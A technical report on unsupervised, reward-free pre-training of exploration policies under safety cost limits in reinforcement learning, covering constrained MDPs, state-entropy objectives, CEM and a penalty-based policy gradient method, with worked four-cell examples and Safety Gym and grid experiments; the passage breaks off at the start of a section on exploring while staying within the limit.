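# Unsupervised pre-training of policies for safe reinforcement learning

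## What reward-free pre-training under safety constraints means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the program that makes the decisions, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also make few or no errors that cause damage. Unsupervised pre-training lets the agent do part of its learning before it has a task. The agent trains in an environment that marks unsafe events but offers no task reward, and learns a policy that reaches much of the environment while keeping unsafe events under a limit. That policy later helps the agent learn a task with fewer accidents.

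### A robot, its rewards and its costs

A small robot with two driven wheels is in a room where some patches of the floor are hazards that it should avoid. It will later be sent to a particular spot, but nobody has decided which. At every time step the robot is in a *state* (its position, heading and speed, and the readings of its distance sensors) and takes an *action* (how hard to turn each wheel). Its *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves the robot into the next state. Once there is a task, the environment also returns a number after each step, the *reward*, for example 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps is the *return*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness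 in the policy and the environment.

Such a robot learns about hazards by driving into them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments of the same name, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and may hit people working nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but not every system can be enclosed. In *CEM*, Yang and Spaan (2023) give the example of power networks, where an agent that explores without limits could cause a blackout. Most training avoids the problem by using a simulator. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to stop working for systems that interact with people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate well enough.

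Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event may not make an agent safe. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer cannot tell from the size of the fine how many collisions will result until the car has been trained. Ray and colleagues add that too heavy a penalty can prevent the agent from learning anything. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets that rate.

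The *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the standard way to write this down. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a cost limit $d$, a horizon $T$ and a distribution $\iota$ over starting states. The cost is a second number that the environment returns at every step, separate from the reward. The agent's problem is then

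$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

If the cost is 1 for each step in a hazard and $d = 25$, the robot may spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general form with several cost functions, each with its own limit.

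Many papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which makes long problems more tractable. Yang and Spaan object that real limits are rarely discounted this way. An electric vehicle, for example, is limited by its battery, and using a unit of charge drains the battery as much at the end of a trip as at the beginning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard at step 200 would count for about 13% as much as one at the start.

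### Training before the task exists

Developers often train agents in a laboratory or a simulator before sending them into the world, and they may not yet know what task the agents will do. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) addresses this situation. Pre-training could also save repeated work, because an agent that has learned one task by maximizing one reward has to start again for the next, whereas models of images and language adapt quickly to new tasks after long training on unlabelled data. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) applies this kind of pre-training to reinforcement learning. In that paper, a well-prepared agent is one that can visit any state with high probability, because a later task could place its reward in any state. The robot's goal may turn out to be anywhere in the room, so the robot should be able to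 get anywhere except the hazards.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for reward-free pre-training, standardized the procedure in two phases. The agent trains for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps with one, and is scored on its task performance at the end of the second phase. Neither phase includes a cost signal, so the agent is not penalized for anything it does to itself or its surroundings.

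Under safety constraints, the agent receives its new state and the cost it has just incurred after each step, but no task reward. In place of the task reward, it uses an *intrinsic reward*, a signal that it computes for itself, for instance from how unfamiliar the new state is.

"Unsupervised" therefore means only "without task reward". Somebody still has to decide what counts as unsafe and set the limit, and a real robot also needs a sensor or other means to detect when something unsafe happens. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward function does, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They answer that an agent can learn a cost function from human judgements, as it can a reward function, and that costs should carry over between tasks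 better than rewards do. For example, "Do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows the first part of this answer by inferring the constraint from preferences, which are still a signal from outside the agent.

Pre-training under safety constraints depends on the cost function staying the same across tasks. If it changed with every task, learning to respect it beforehand would be of little use.

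### State entropy and policy entropy

Pre-training needs a measure of how well a policy covers the environment. Let $\rho_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that the robot is in state $s$ at step $t$ when it follows $\pi$. The average over the episode,

$$\rho_T^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t^{\pi}(s),$$

is the share of time that the policy spends in each state, its *occupancy measure*. *State entropy* is the entropy of this distribution, $H(\rho_T^{\pi}) = -\sum_s \rho_T^{\pi}(s)\log\rho_T^{\pi}(s)$, with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. It is largest when the policy spreads its visits evenly over all states and zero when the robot never leaves one of them.

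*Policy entropy* is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's actions. It measures how random the choice of action is in each state, regardless of where the actions lead.

A corridor shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the robot starts in the middle of a long row of cells and moves one cell left or right at each step, for 100 steps. If it tosses a fair coin every time, its policy entropy is one bit, the most that two actions allow. Yet most of its moves cancel out. At the end it is within ten cells of its starting point about 73% of the time, and its state entropy is below 4.9 bits, less than an even spread over 30 cells would give. If instead it always drives right, its policy entropy is zero, but it visits 100 different cells and its state entropy is 6.6 bits. (It also never sees the left half of the corridor, so a high state entropy does not by itself guarantee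 that every goal is within reach.)

A policy can have high entropy and still explore little. Yang and colleagues make this point about robots with continuous states and actions, and Yang and Spaan observed it in three simulated navigation environments. Their agents that maximized policy entropy under a cost limit became safe but did not increase their state entropy much.

With state entropy as the objective, the constrained problem needs no task reward:

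$$\max_{\pi}\ H(\rho_T^{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

Yang and Spaan call this task-agnostic safe exploration. Their CEM algorithm solves it approximately by raising a weight on cost when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays within the limit. They add that the problem is only interesting when episodes start from a small set of states, since a robot that starts at a random place every time would cover the room without learning anything.

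### Four kinds of intrinsic objective

State entropy is the main objective in safe pre-training, but there are others. Methods that maximize state entropy typically give the agent a larger reward for a state that is far from its nearest neighbours in a sample of its experience. This rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been, without requiring a full map of where it has been.

Methods based on policy entropy reward the agent for acting at random. This takes little compute, and common algorithms such as soft actor-critic already include an entropy term. The corridor example shows the weakness of this approach.

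A third possibility is to reward model uncertainty. The agent learns to predict what its actions will do, and its intrinsic reward is high where the prediction is wrong or where several learned predictors disagree. The robot would seek out a part of the floor where its wheels slip in an unfamiliar way, and would stop seeking it out once it could predict the slipping.

Skill diversity methods instead produce a collection of behaviours. The policy takes a code $w$ as an extra input, and each code selects a *skill*. Training maximizes the mutual information between the code and the states that follow, $I(s;w) = H(w) - H(w \mid s)$, so that an observer could infer the code from where the robot goes. Liu and Abbeel criticize methods of this form for exploring too little. For example, if each of five skills takes the robot to a different spot a few centimetres from the start, an observer can already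 tell them apart perfectly, so moving farther would not increase the objective.

Laskin and colleagues sort the field into data-based methods (state entropy), knowledge-based methods (prediction error and model uncertainty) and competence-based methods (skills). *AMPED* (2025) uses the same categories and combines elements of all three in one method. Policy entropy is not a separate category in that scheme, but this report treats it as one because safe reinforcement learning uses it so widely.

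None of these objectives includes a penalty for danger, so only the cost limit discourages the robot from entering hazards. If anything, the objectives that reward novelty encourage it to enter them, since a hazard it has never entered is by definition novel.

### Safe at the end, or safe while learning

In this field, "safe" can refer to two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the finished policy is *safe in expectation*, meaning that its average total cost per episode is at most $d$. The other is that the agent was *safe during training*, meaning that every policy it ran while learning respected the limit. A robot that has driven into hazards ten thousand times and now avoids them is safe in expectation but was not safe during training. Yang and colleagues write that SAC-Lagrangian, a widely used constrained algorithm, arrives at a safe policy by the end of training but may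 be unsafe before then. Ray and colleagues think unsafe training is unavoidable for algorithms that keep no memory of past experience and no model of their environment, because such algorithms must keep having unsafe experiences in order to learn from them.

A finished policy can satisfy the constraint and still have some very unsafe episodes, because the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose that 90 episodes in 100 have no cost and the other ten have a cost of 250 each. The average is 25, so with $d = 25$ the policy is safe in expectation, although one episode in ten has ten times the cost limit. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), argues that lowering the limit may not fix this, because the worst episodes can remain bad while the average falls. Some stricter constraints limit the probability of a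 high total cost, and others limit the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. Setting the limit to zero is also stricter where costs cannot be negative, because an average of zero then means that practically no episode has any cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for this reason in its comparison of constrained algorithms.

The claim an experiment supports depends on what is measured. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode was within the limit. Because the cost rate is an average, a run with terrible early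 episodes can still pass if it goes on long enough, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. A low cost rate therefore does not establish safety during training in the full sense.

Pre-training allows safety requirements to differ between the two phases, because violations affect different people in each. Yang and colleagues call the reward-free environment the *source task* and the later environment, which has a reward, the *target task*. Their source task is a simulator or a laboratory and permits unsafe actions. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, and in a laboratory the people who agreed to the experiment pay for repairs. In the target task, violations would affect whoever is near the robot, so the aim is to stay within the safety limit from the start. The pre-trained policy then acts as a guide, supplying safe actions while a new policy, the student, learns the task.

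So in the first phase it may be enough for the finished policy to be safe, while in the second the agent has to be safe as it learns. To divide the work this way, Yang and colleagues have to assume that the source and target environments share the same actions, that the source reproduces everything that affects cost in the target, and that the source's cost limit is no looser than the target's. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, some of the violations will happen in the real room instead of in simulation. Where no adequate simulator or laboratory exists, pre-training has to take place in the real world. The robot then has to be safe during training in both phases, and in the first it has no earlier policy to fall back on.

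### The Safety Gym tasks

Much of the experimental work on these questions uses Safety Gym or its successor. Each environment combines a simulated robot, a task and a level of difficulty, and is usually named after all three, as in PointGoal1. The Point robot moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, much like the robot in the running example. Doggo walks on four legs and is much harder to control.

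In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked area, after which a new one appears elsewhere. In Button, it has to touch whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it moves a box to a marked area. The robot also has to avoid several kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so incurs a cost. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. Level 0 has none of these, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The robot detects them with a simulated lidar, which reports how near objects of each kind are in each direction. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

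By default, the cost is 1 at each step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. Across the 18 environments with obstacles, they compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with versions of PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, that adjust a weight on cost during training. The adjusted versions cut the cost above the limit to 2.6% (PPO) and 1.8% (TRPO) of plain PPO's. But the methods of 2019 could not avoid hazards and do the task well at the same time. The adjusted versions' returns fell to 24% and 33% of plain PPO's, and with Doggo to almost nothing.

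Safety Gym depended on a software library that was no longer maintained after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, with more robots and tasks. Researchers still use it to test new methods, such as the safety filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

For pre-training, experimenters can remove the reward and keep the costs. This hides the task from the agent better in some environments than in others. In the Goal task, the hazards are the same wherever the goal is. In the Button task, touching a wrong button also has a cost, and which buttons are wrong depends on which one is the goal, so the cost signal can carry information about the task that the agent is supposed to lack. Ray and colleagues suggested using Safety Gym to study agents that move to a new task under unchanged safety requirements. They worried that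 an agent might forget how to be safe once it had a new objective.

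## Theory: maximizing state coverage under a cost limit

The pre-training problem is to maximize the state entropy $H(\rho)$ while keeping an episode's expected cost within the limit $d$, where $\rho$ is short for the occupancy measure $\rho_T^{\pi}$. If the cost depends only on the state, the expected cost is $T\sum_s \rho(s)\,c(s)$, so both it and the entropy depend only on how the robot divides its time among the states.

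Suppose the floor of the room consists of four cells and the robot can divide its time among them however it likes. One cell is a hazard that costs 1 per step, and the other three cost nothing. An episode has 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 100, so the robot may spend at most a tenth of its time in the hazard. Without the limit, it would maximize its entropy by spending a quarter of its time in each cell, which gives an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ and a cost of 250. With the limit, the best shares are 0.1 for the hazard and 0.3 for each of the other cells, and the entropy is 1.314. If the limit is zero, the robot can't enter the hazard at all, and the entropy falls to $\ln 3 = 1.099$. In this room, reducing the cost from 250 to 100 lowers the entropy by about 5%, and reducing it to zero lowers the entropy by about 21%.

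### Why no fixed reward expresses entropy

An ordinary reward assigns a number $r(s)$ to each state, so the expected return $T\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$ is linear in the occupancy measure. In the four-cell room, a robot that maximizes this return goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. If several cells tie for the highest reward, the robot gets the same return however it divides its time among them. So no choice of four rewards makes an even spread better than every alternative.

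*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with one state and two actions. For any reward function, some policy that always takes the same action is optimal, but the policy with the highest entropy over states and actions takes each action half the time.

With entropy, the value of a visit depends on how often the policy already goes there. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the time spent in state $s$ is

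$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \rho(s)} = -\ln \rho(s) - 1 ,$$

which is large for rarely visited states and falls as the visits increase. An agent can use this derivative as a reward if it recomputes it every time the policy changes. Freezing it at the optimum does not work. At the even spread all four cells have the same derivative, so the frozen reward would be the same everywhere and the robot would have no reason to leave its starting cell. Yang and Spaan make a related objection to the usual bonuses for novelty, which encourage exploration but are hard to turn into a reward that explicitly maximizes state entropy.

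Bagatella and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adding policy entropy to a fixed reward. They prove that for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure, some reward of this kind leads to a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. The agent still has to search for that reward, and their problem has no separate cost limit.

### Convex in the visits, not in the network's parameters

A maximization problem is convex if its objective is concave and its set of allowed solutions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. Every local maximum of such a problem is global, so an algorithm that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of two occupancy measures has at least the average of their entropies. The cost is linear, so a mixture of two occupancy measures within the limit is also within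 the limit.

It remains to check that the occupancy measures themselves form a convex set. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a discounted version that counts pairs of states and actions,

$$\lambda^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a) .$$

The time the robot spends in a state has to equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from elsewhere:

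$$\sum_a \lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\iota(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\lambda(s,a) .$$

These equations are linear, so with finitely many states and actions, their non-negative solutions form a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. The cost limit cuts off part of this set along another flat side. Every solution corresponds to a policy, which we can recover by dividing $\lambda(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. (With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the same argument works if the policy may also depend on the time step.) For a small environment with known transition probabilities, standard convex optimization could therefore find the best occupancy measure directly. Wolf and colleagues argue that earlier methods that use explicit occupancy measures and a model of the environment do not scale to large or continuous environments.

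When the agent uses a neural network to turn sensor readings into action probabilities, it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, and the problem is not convex in $\theta$. Suppose that a cell lies behind two doors and the robot goes through each door with the same probability $p$, so it reaches the cell with probability $p^2$. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ reaches the cell half the time, but a robot with the average value, $p = 0.5$, reaches it only a quarter of the time. Averaging the policies' parameters therefore does not average how often they visit each state, and the layers of a network make the relation between parameters and visits even more complicated. As a result, an algorithm that improves $\theta$ in small steps may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

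### The Lagrangian and the safety weight

The usual way to handle the limit is to charge the agent for exceeding it. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

$$L(\pi,\omega) = H(\rho) - \omega\left(T\sum_s\rho(s)\,c(s) - d\right), \qquad \omega \ge 0 ,$$

where the multiplier $\omega$ is the *safety weight*, the price in entropy of one unit of cost. For a policy that exceeds the limit, a large enough $\omega$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. For a policy within the limit, the lowest value is $H(\rho)$, at $\omega = 0$. Maximizing over policies the lowest value that $\omega$ can produce therefore gives back the original problem. Yang and Spaan solve the problem in the opposite order, $\min_{\omega\ge 0}\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\omega)$. When both orders give the same value, *strong duality* holds. In a convex problem, it is enough that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

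For a fixed $\omega$, the four-cell problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, moving a little time from one cell to another must not change $L$, so $-\ln\rho(s) - \omega T c(s)$ has to be equal for all cells. Hence

$$\rho(s) \propto e^{-\omega T c(s)} .$$

The hazard gets $e^{-\omega T}$ times as much time as a free cell. To meet the limit of 100, this ratio must be $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$, so $\omega T = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$. This is the multiplier on the share of time in the hazard. The entropy for $d = 0$ is also $\ln 3$, but this is a coincidence. The multiplier on total cost is a thousand times smaller, $\omega \approx 0.0011$. It is the rate at which entropy increases with the limit, so raising the limit by ten units of cost raises the entropy by about 0.01.

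An agent does not know the right weight beforehand, so it alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current weight, then measures the average cost $\hat{C}$ of the episodes it has just run and sets

$$\omega \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \omega + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. The weight settles when the cost equals the limit, or at zero if the limit makes no difference.

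If the four-cell robot starts with $\omega = 0$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, and finds the best policy for each weight, its cost starts at 250, falls to 223 and then 202, and gradually approaches 100. The final policy is safe in expectation, but every policy before it exceeds the limit, so the robot is not safe during training. With $d = 0$ the weight never settles, because it grows as long as the robot spends any time in the hazard, and the ratio $e^{-\omega T}$ approaches zero but never reaches it.

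### Discounted costs for the policy, real costs for the weight

Both updates need the total cost of an episode. This total, summed over hundreds of steps, varies a great deal between episodes, which makes it hard to estimate how to improve the policy. In Yang and Spaan's algorithm, CEM, the policy update therefore reduces discounted costs, which vary less, while the weight update uses the undiscounted total.

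This could go wrong if the two costs led the policy to different solutions, but Yang and Spaan prove a theorem to rule that out. Let $g(\theta)$ be the policy's expected real cost minus $d$, and let $f(\theta)$ be its state entropy. Suppose the policy $\theta^*$ and the weight $\omega^*$ satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for a solution to a constrained problem. By the theorem, replacing $g$ in the policy update with $h(g)$, for any strictly increasing function $h$, leaves $\theta^*$ a solution and changes only the weight, to $\omega^*/h'(0)$.

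The proof, which Yang gives in his thesis, is short. The conditions require that $\nabla f(\theta^*) = \omega^*\nabla g(\theta^*)$ and that $\omega^* g(\theta^*) = 0$. If $\omega^* = 0$, the limit has no influence and neither does $h$. Otherwise $g(\theta^*) = 0$, so by the chain rule the gradient of $h(g)$ at $\theta^*$ is $h'(0)\,\nabla g(\theta^*)$. It points in the same direction as before with a different length, and dividing the weight by $h'(0)$ makes up for the difference. (Strictly, $h'(0)$ has to be positive, which not every increasing function satisfies: $x^3$ has slope zero at the origin.)

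To apply the theorem, the discounted cost has to be an increasing function of the real one. Yang and Spaan argue that this is approximately true. If the expected cost is about the same at every step, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \approx \frac{1}{T(1-\gamma)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\right] ,$$

and scaling the limit in the same way gives $\bar{d} = d/(T(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the four-cell limit becomes 10 instead of 100 and the multiplier about 0.011 instead of 0.0011. The product of cost and weight stays the same, so the best policy does too.

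Yang and Spaan require episodes much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Episodes in Yang's experiments had between 300 and 1,200 steps, so the shortest meet this condition only loosely. The approximation also requires costs to be spread evenly over time. If a policy spends 100 consecutive steps of a 1,000-step episode in the hazard, its discounted cost is about 63 when those are the first 100 steps and about 0.4 when they come just after the halfway point, but the approximation gives 10 in both cases.

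This probably affects CEM less than one would expect from the numbers. Its policy update averages over all the states the robot visited and accounts for what follows each of them, so hazards late in the episode affect the update. But it can miss a cost that comes hundreds of steps after the action that caused it, as when the robot turns into a long one-way passage with a hazard at the end.

The theorem also does not show that the algorithm reaches such a solution. In a nonconvex problem, a policy can satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions without being optimal.

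### Do the alternating updates converge?

Yang and Spaan claim that CEM converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, relying on a theorem that Qin, Chen and Fan proved in 2021 for reinforcement learning with constraints on the state density. Its two main assumptions are that the function $\omega g(\rho) - H(\rho)$ is strongly convex in the density $\rho$, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\mu > 0$, and that each policy update comes within a fixed error $\epsilon$ of the best possible value for the current safety weight. Under these assumptions, if the step size for the weight is at most $\mu$, the weight ends up within $\psi\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$ of an optimal one, for some constant $\psi$.

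Yang and Spaan acknowledge in their paper that strong convexity may fail, and suggest adding a regularization term to enforce it. In a thesis published the same year, Yang states without qualification that negative entropy is strongly convex. This is true for finitely many states, because the second derivative of $\rho\ln\rho$ is $1/\rho$, which is at least 1 since no share of time exceeds 1. In a continuous room, however, $\rho$ is a density and can be arbitrarily high if the robot stays within a small area, so $1/\rho$ can get arbitrarily close to zero. Yang and Spaan's caution is therefore justified in the continuous case, if the distance between densities is measured in the usual squared sense.

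The bound on the error is a much stronger assumption. For each safety weight, the agent has to find a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's value, and this problem is no longer convex once a neural network represents the policy. CEM takes a limited number of small steps from the current policy, using an entropy that it estimates from samples. The argument does not show that $\epsilon$ is small or that it shrinks with more training.

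Even a small $\epsilon$ can matter for safety. If the four-cell robot has the correct safety weight but its policy falls short of the best value of the Lagrangian by 0.01, less than 1% of the entropy, it may spend 14.5% of its time in the hazard, at a cost of 145, instead of 10%.

Wolf and colleagues call CEM a heuristic method with no global convergence guarantee, even in environments small enough to list every state. That description is fair, because Yang and Spaan's result assumes a lot about the policy updates. CEM may still work well, but the case for it has to come from experiments.

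### A penalty in place of the safety weight

Wolf and colleagues propose a method with a stronger guarantee, which they call Policy Gradient Penalty. It has no safety weight to adjust. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the amount by which an occupancy measure exceeds the limit, for example the share of time in the hazard minus 0.1. The method minimizes

$$-H(\lambda) + \beta\,[R(\lambda)]_+^2 ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Each round has four steps.

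1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. It estimates the occupancy measure $\hat{\lambda}$ by counting how often each pair of state and action occurs, with later visits discounted.
3. It computes a *pseudo-reward* for each pair, the derivative of the objective with its sign reversed: $-\ln\hat{\lambda}(s,a) - 1 - 2\beta\,[R(\hat{\lambda})]_+\,c(s,a)$.
4. It treats the pseudo-reward as an ordinary reward and takes one policy gradient step, which makes actions that led to high totals more likely. Then it discards the pseudo-reward and starts again.

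The pseudo-reward is thus the recomputed derivative, and a fixed reward cannot replace it. With $\beta = 10$, actions ignored, and the robot's time initially spread evenly over the four cells, each free cell has a pseudo-reward of 0.39. The hazard's pseudo-reward is the same 0.39 minus a penalty of $2 \times 10 \times 0.15 = 3$, or about $-2.6$. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the share of time the robot spends in the hazard drops towards a tenth.

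The agent estimates both the occupancy and the gradient from the same batch, so their errors are correlated and the gradient estimate is biased. Wolf and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as the batches grow and the episodes get longer, so the agent does not need to collect a separate batch for each estimate.

The factor $2\beta[R]_+$ takes the place of the multiplier, so it must be positive at the solution whenever the limit binds. This requires $R > 0$, which means the method settles above the limit. In the four-cell room, the final cost is about 137 with $\beta = 10$, 105 with $\beta = 100$ and 100.5 with $\beta = 1{,}000$. A designer who needs a cost of at most 100 has to choose a large $\beta$ or set the limit a little lower.

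### What the guarantee covers

Wolf and colleagues prove a *last-iterate* guarantee, which applies to the policy the agent has when training stops. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, this policy's expected entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and its expected violation is at most $\varepsilon$. Earlier policies may exceed the cost limit by any amount. With $\beta$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, training takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes each, or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about 64. Wolf and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee for constrained entropy maximization with general policy parameters in which the number of samples grows only polynomially, and they expect a better analysis to reduce that number.

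The proof applies to finite sets of states and actions and depends on what Wolf and colleagues call hidden convexity. Suppose the occupancy measure determines the policy's parameters, and small changes in one correspond to small changes in the other. Then a straight line towards the best occupancy measure corresponds to a path through the parameters along which the objective improves, so the agent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

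Wolf and colleagues verify this condition for a policy stored as a table, provided that an episode has some chance of starting in every state. That excludes the case Yang and Spaan care about, where episodes start from only a few states. Typical neural networks do not satisfy the condition either, because different parameters, even very close ones, can produce exactly the same policy.

The guarantee on cost also requires strong duality with a finite multiplier. Wolf and colleagues write that, for a linear cost limit, this holds whenever some policy meets the limit. At a limit of zero, that condition is not sufficient for ordinary entropy. In the four-cell room, the robot can avoid the hazard completely, but no finite multiplier makes it do so. This gap matters in practice because a designer would choose a limit of zero for accidents that must never happen.

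### Why an average over training is not a policy

Wolf and colleagues know of only one earlier model-free policy gradient method for the same constrained problem, from *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It alternates between updating the policy and a multiplier, and like the penalty method, it uses a derivative with respect to the occupancy measure as a reward. According to Wolf and colleagues, its guarantees apply only to averages over training. After $N$ rounds, the average entropy of the $N$ policies is close to the optimum, and their average cost is close to the limit or below it.

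Policies that are too dangerous and policies that are too cautious can cancel out in such an average. Suppose the policies for the four-cell room alternate between costs of 150 and 50. The average cost is exactly 100 and the average entropy is 1.299, only 0.014 below the best possible value. But half of the policies exceed the limit by 50%, and the last one may be among them. A high average entropy does limit such swings, because wider swings lower it. In this example, however, the size of the swing shrinks only with the square root of the gap between the average entropy and the optimum, so making the swing ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller.

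A developer also cannot turn the average into a single policy by averaging the networks' parameters, for the same reason that the robot with $p = 0.5$ did not reach the cell behind two doors half the time. The developer could store all $N$ networks and pick one at random before each episode. This would meet the limit on average, but in the example about half of the episodes would still run a policy that breaks it.

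### Tests on a grid and on a cart with a pole

Wolf and colleagues compared the two methods on a small grid with four holes in the middle, which fits their theory. Each step in a hole has a cost of 50, every other step has a cost of $-0.001$, and the total must not exceed zero. The agent can therefore spend only about one step in 50,000 in a hole, so the limit is nearly a ban. They tuned the learning rates of Ying and colleagues' method and used the best configuration, but its policies kept crossing back and forth over the limit until the end of training. The penalty method mostly stayed within the limit and reached an entropy slightly below that of an agent without one.

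They also tested both methods on a cart that moves along a rail with a pole hanging from it. The cart must stay within 2 units of the centre. To explore all the pole's positions and speeds, the agent must swing it upright, which requires room for the cart to move. The figures below come from policies saved late in training, over 10 runs on the grid and 5 with the cart.

| Share of late policies with | Penalty method | Ying and colleagues' method |
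|---|---|---|
| Grid: violation of at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid: violation of at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart: violation of at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart: violation of at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart: pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The penalty method is clearly steadier, but a few per cent of its late policies still exceeded even the looser tolerance, so a developer would have to check any policy before using it. Wolf and colleagues did not include CEM in the comparison.

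The method needed far less data than the theory requires, and batches of 8 episodes were enough on the grid. Once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further had little effect except to slow training, which took about 2,200 rounds at $\beta = 0.005$ and 10,000 at $\beta = 100$. The minimum $\beta$ depends on the scale of the costs. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they had to raise $\beta$ to get similar results.

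Late in training, the policies moved the cart close to the edge of its permitted range, because using the full range let them swing the pole up faster and then explore for longer. An agent that maximizes entropy can be expected to approach the limit wherever the limit restricts it. It gains nothing by leaving a safety margin, so the designer has to build any margin into the limit.

A third experiment replaced the cost limit with a limit on how far the agent could depart from the behaviour of an existing policy, which always steered a point towards the centre of a square. As Wolf and colleagues loosened the limit, the new policy covered more of the square. If the existing policy is known to be safe, a constraint like this could keep an exploring agent near familiar behaviour even when no one can specify a cost function.

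The theory does not cover the experiments with the cart and the point, because their states and actions are continuous and the agent can no longer count visits. Wolf and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of 16 Gaussian distributions to the states that the agent visited in each round, and they name this estimate as the main bottleneck in continuous environments. The cart and its pole have a state of only four numbers, whereas a Safety Gym robot has dozens of sensor readings, and fitting a density in that many dimensions is much harder. CEM estimates entropy from the distances between neighbouring states, so it does not need to fit a density.

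## Theory: staying within the limit while still exploring

Neither CEM nor the penalty method guarantees safety during training. An agent can only guarantee it by judging whether a policy is safe before running it, which requires some knowledge of the environment from the start.

### An agent that knows nothing will break the limit

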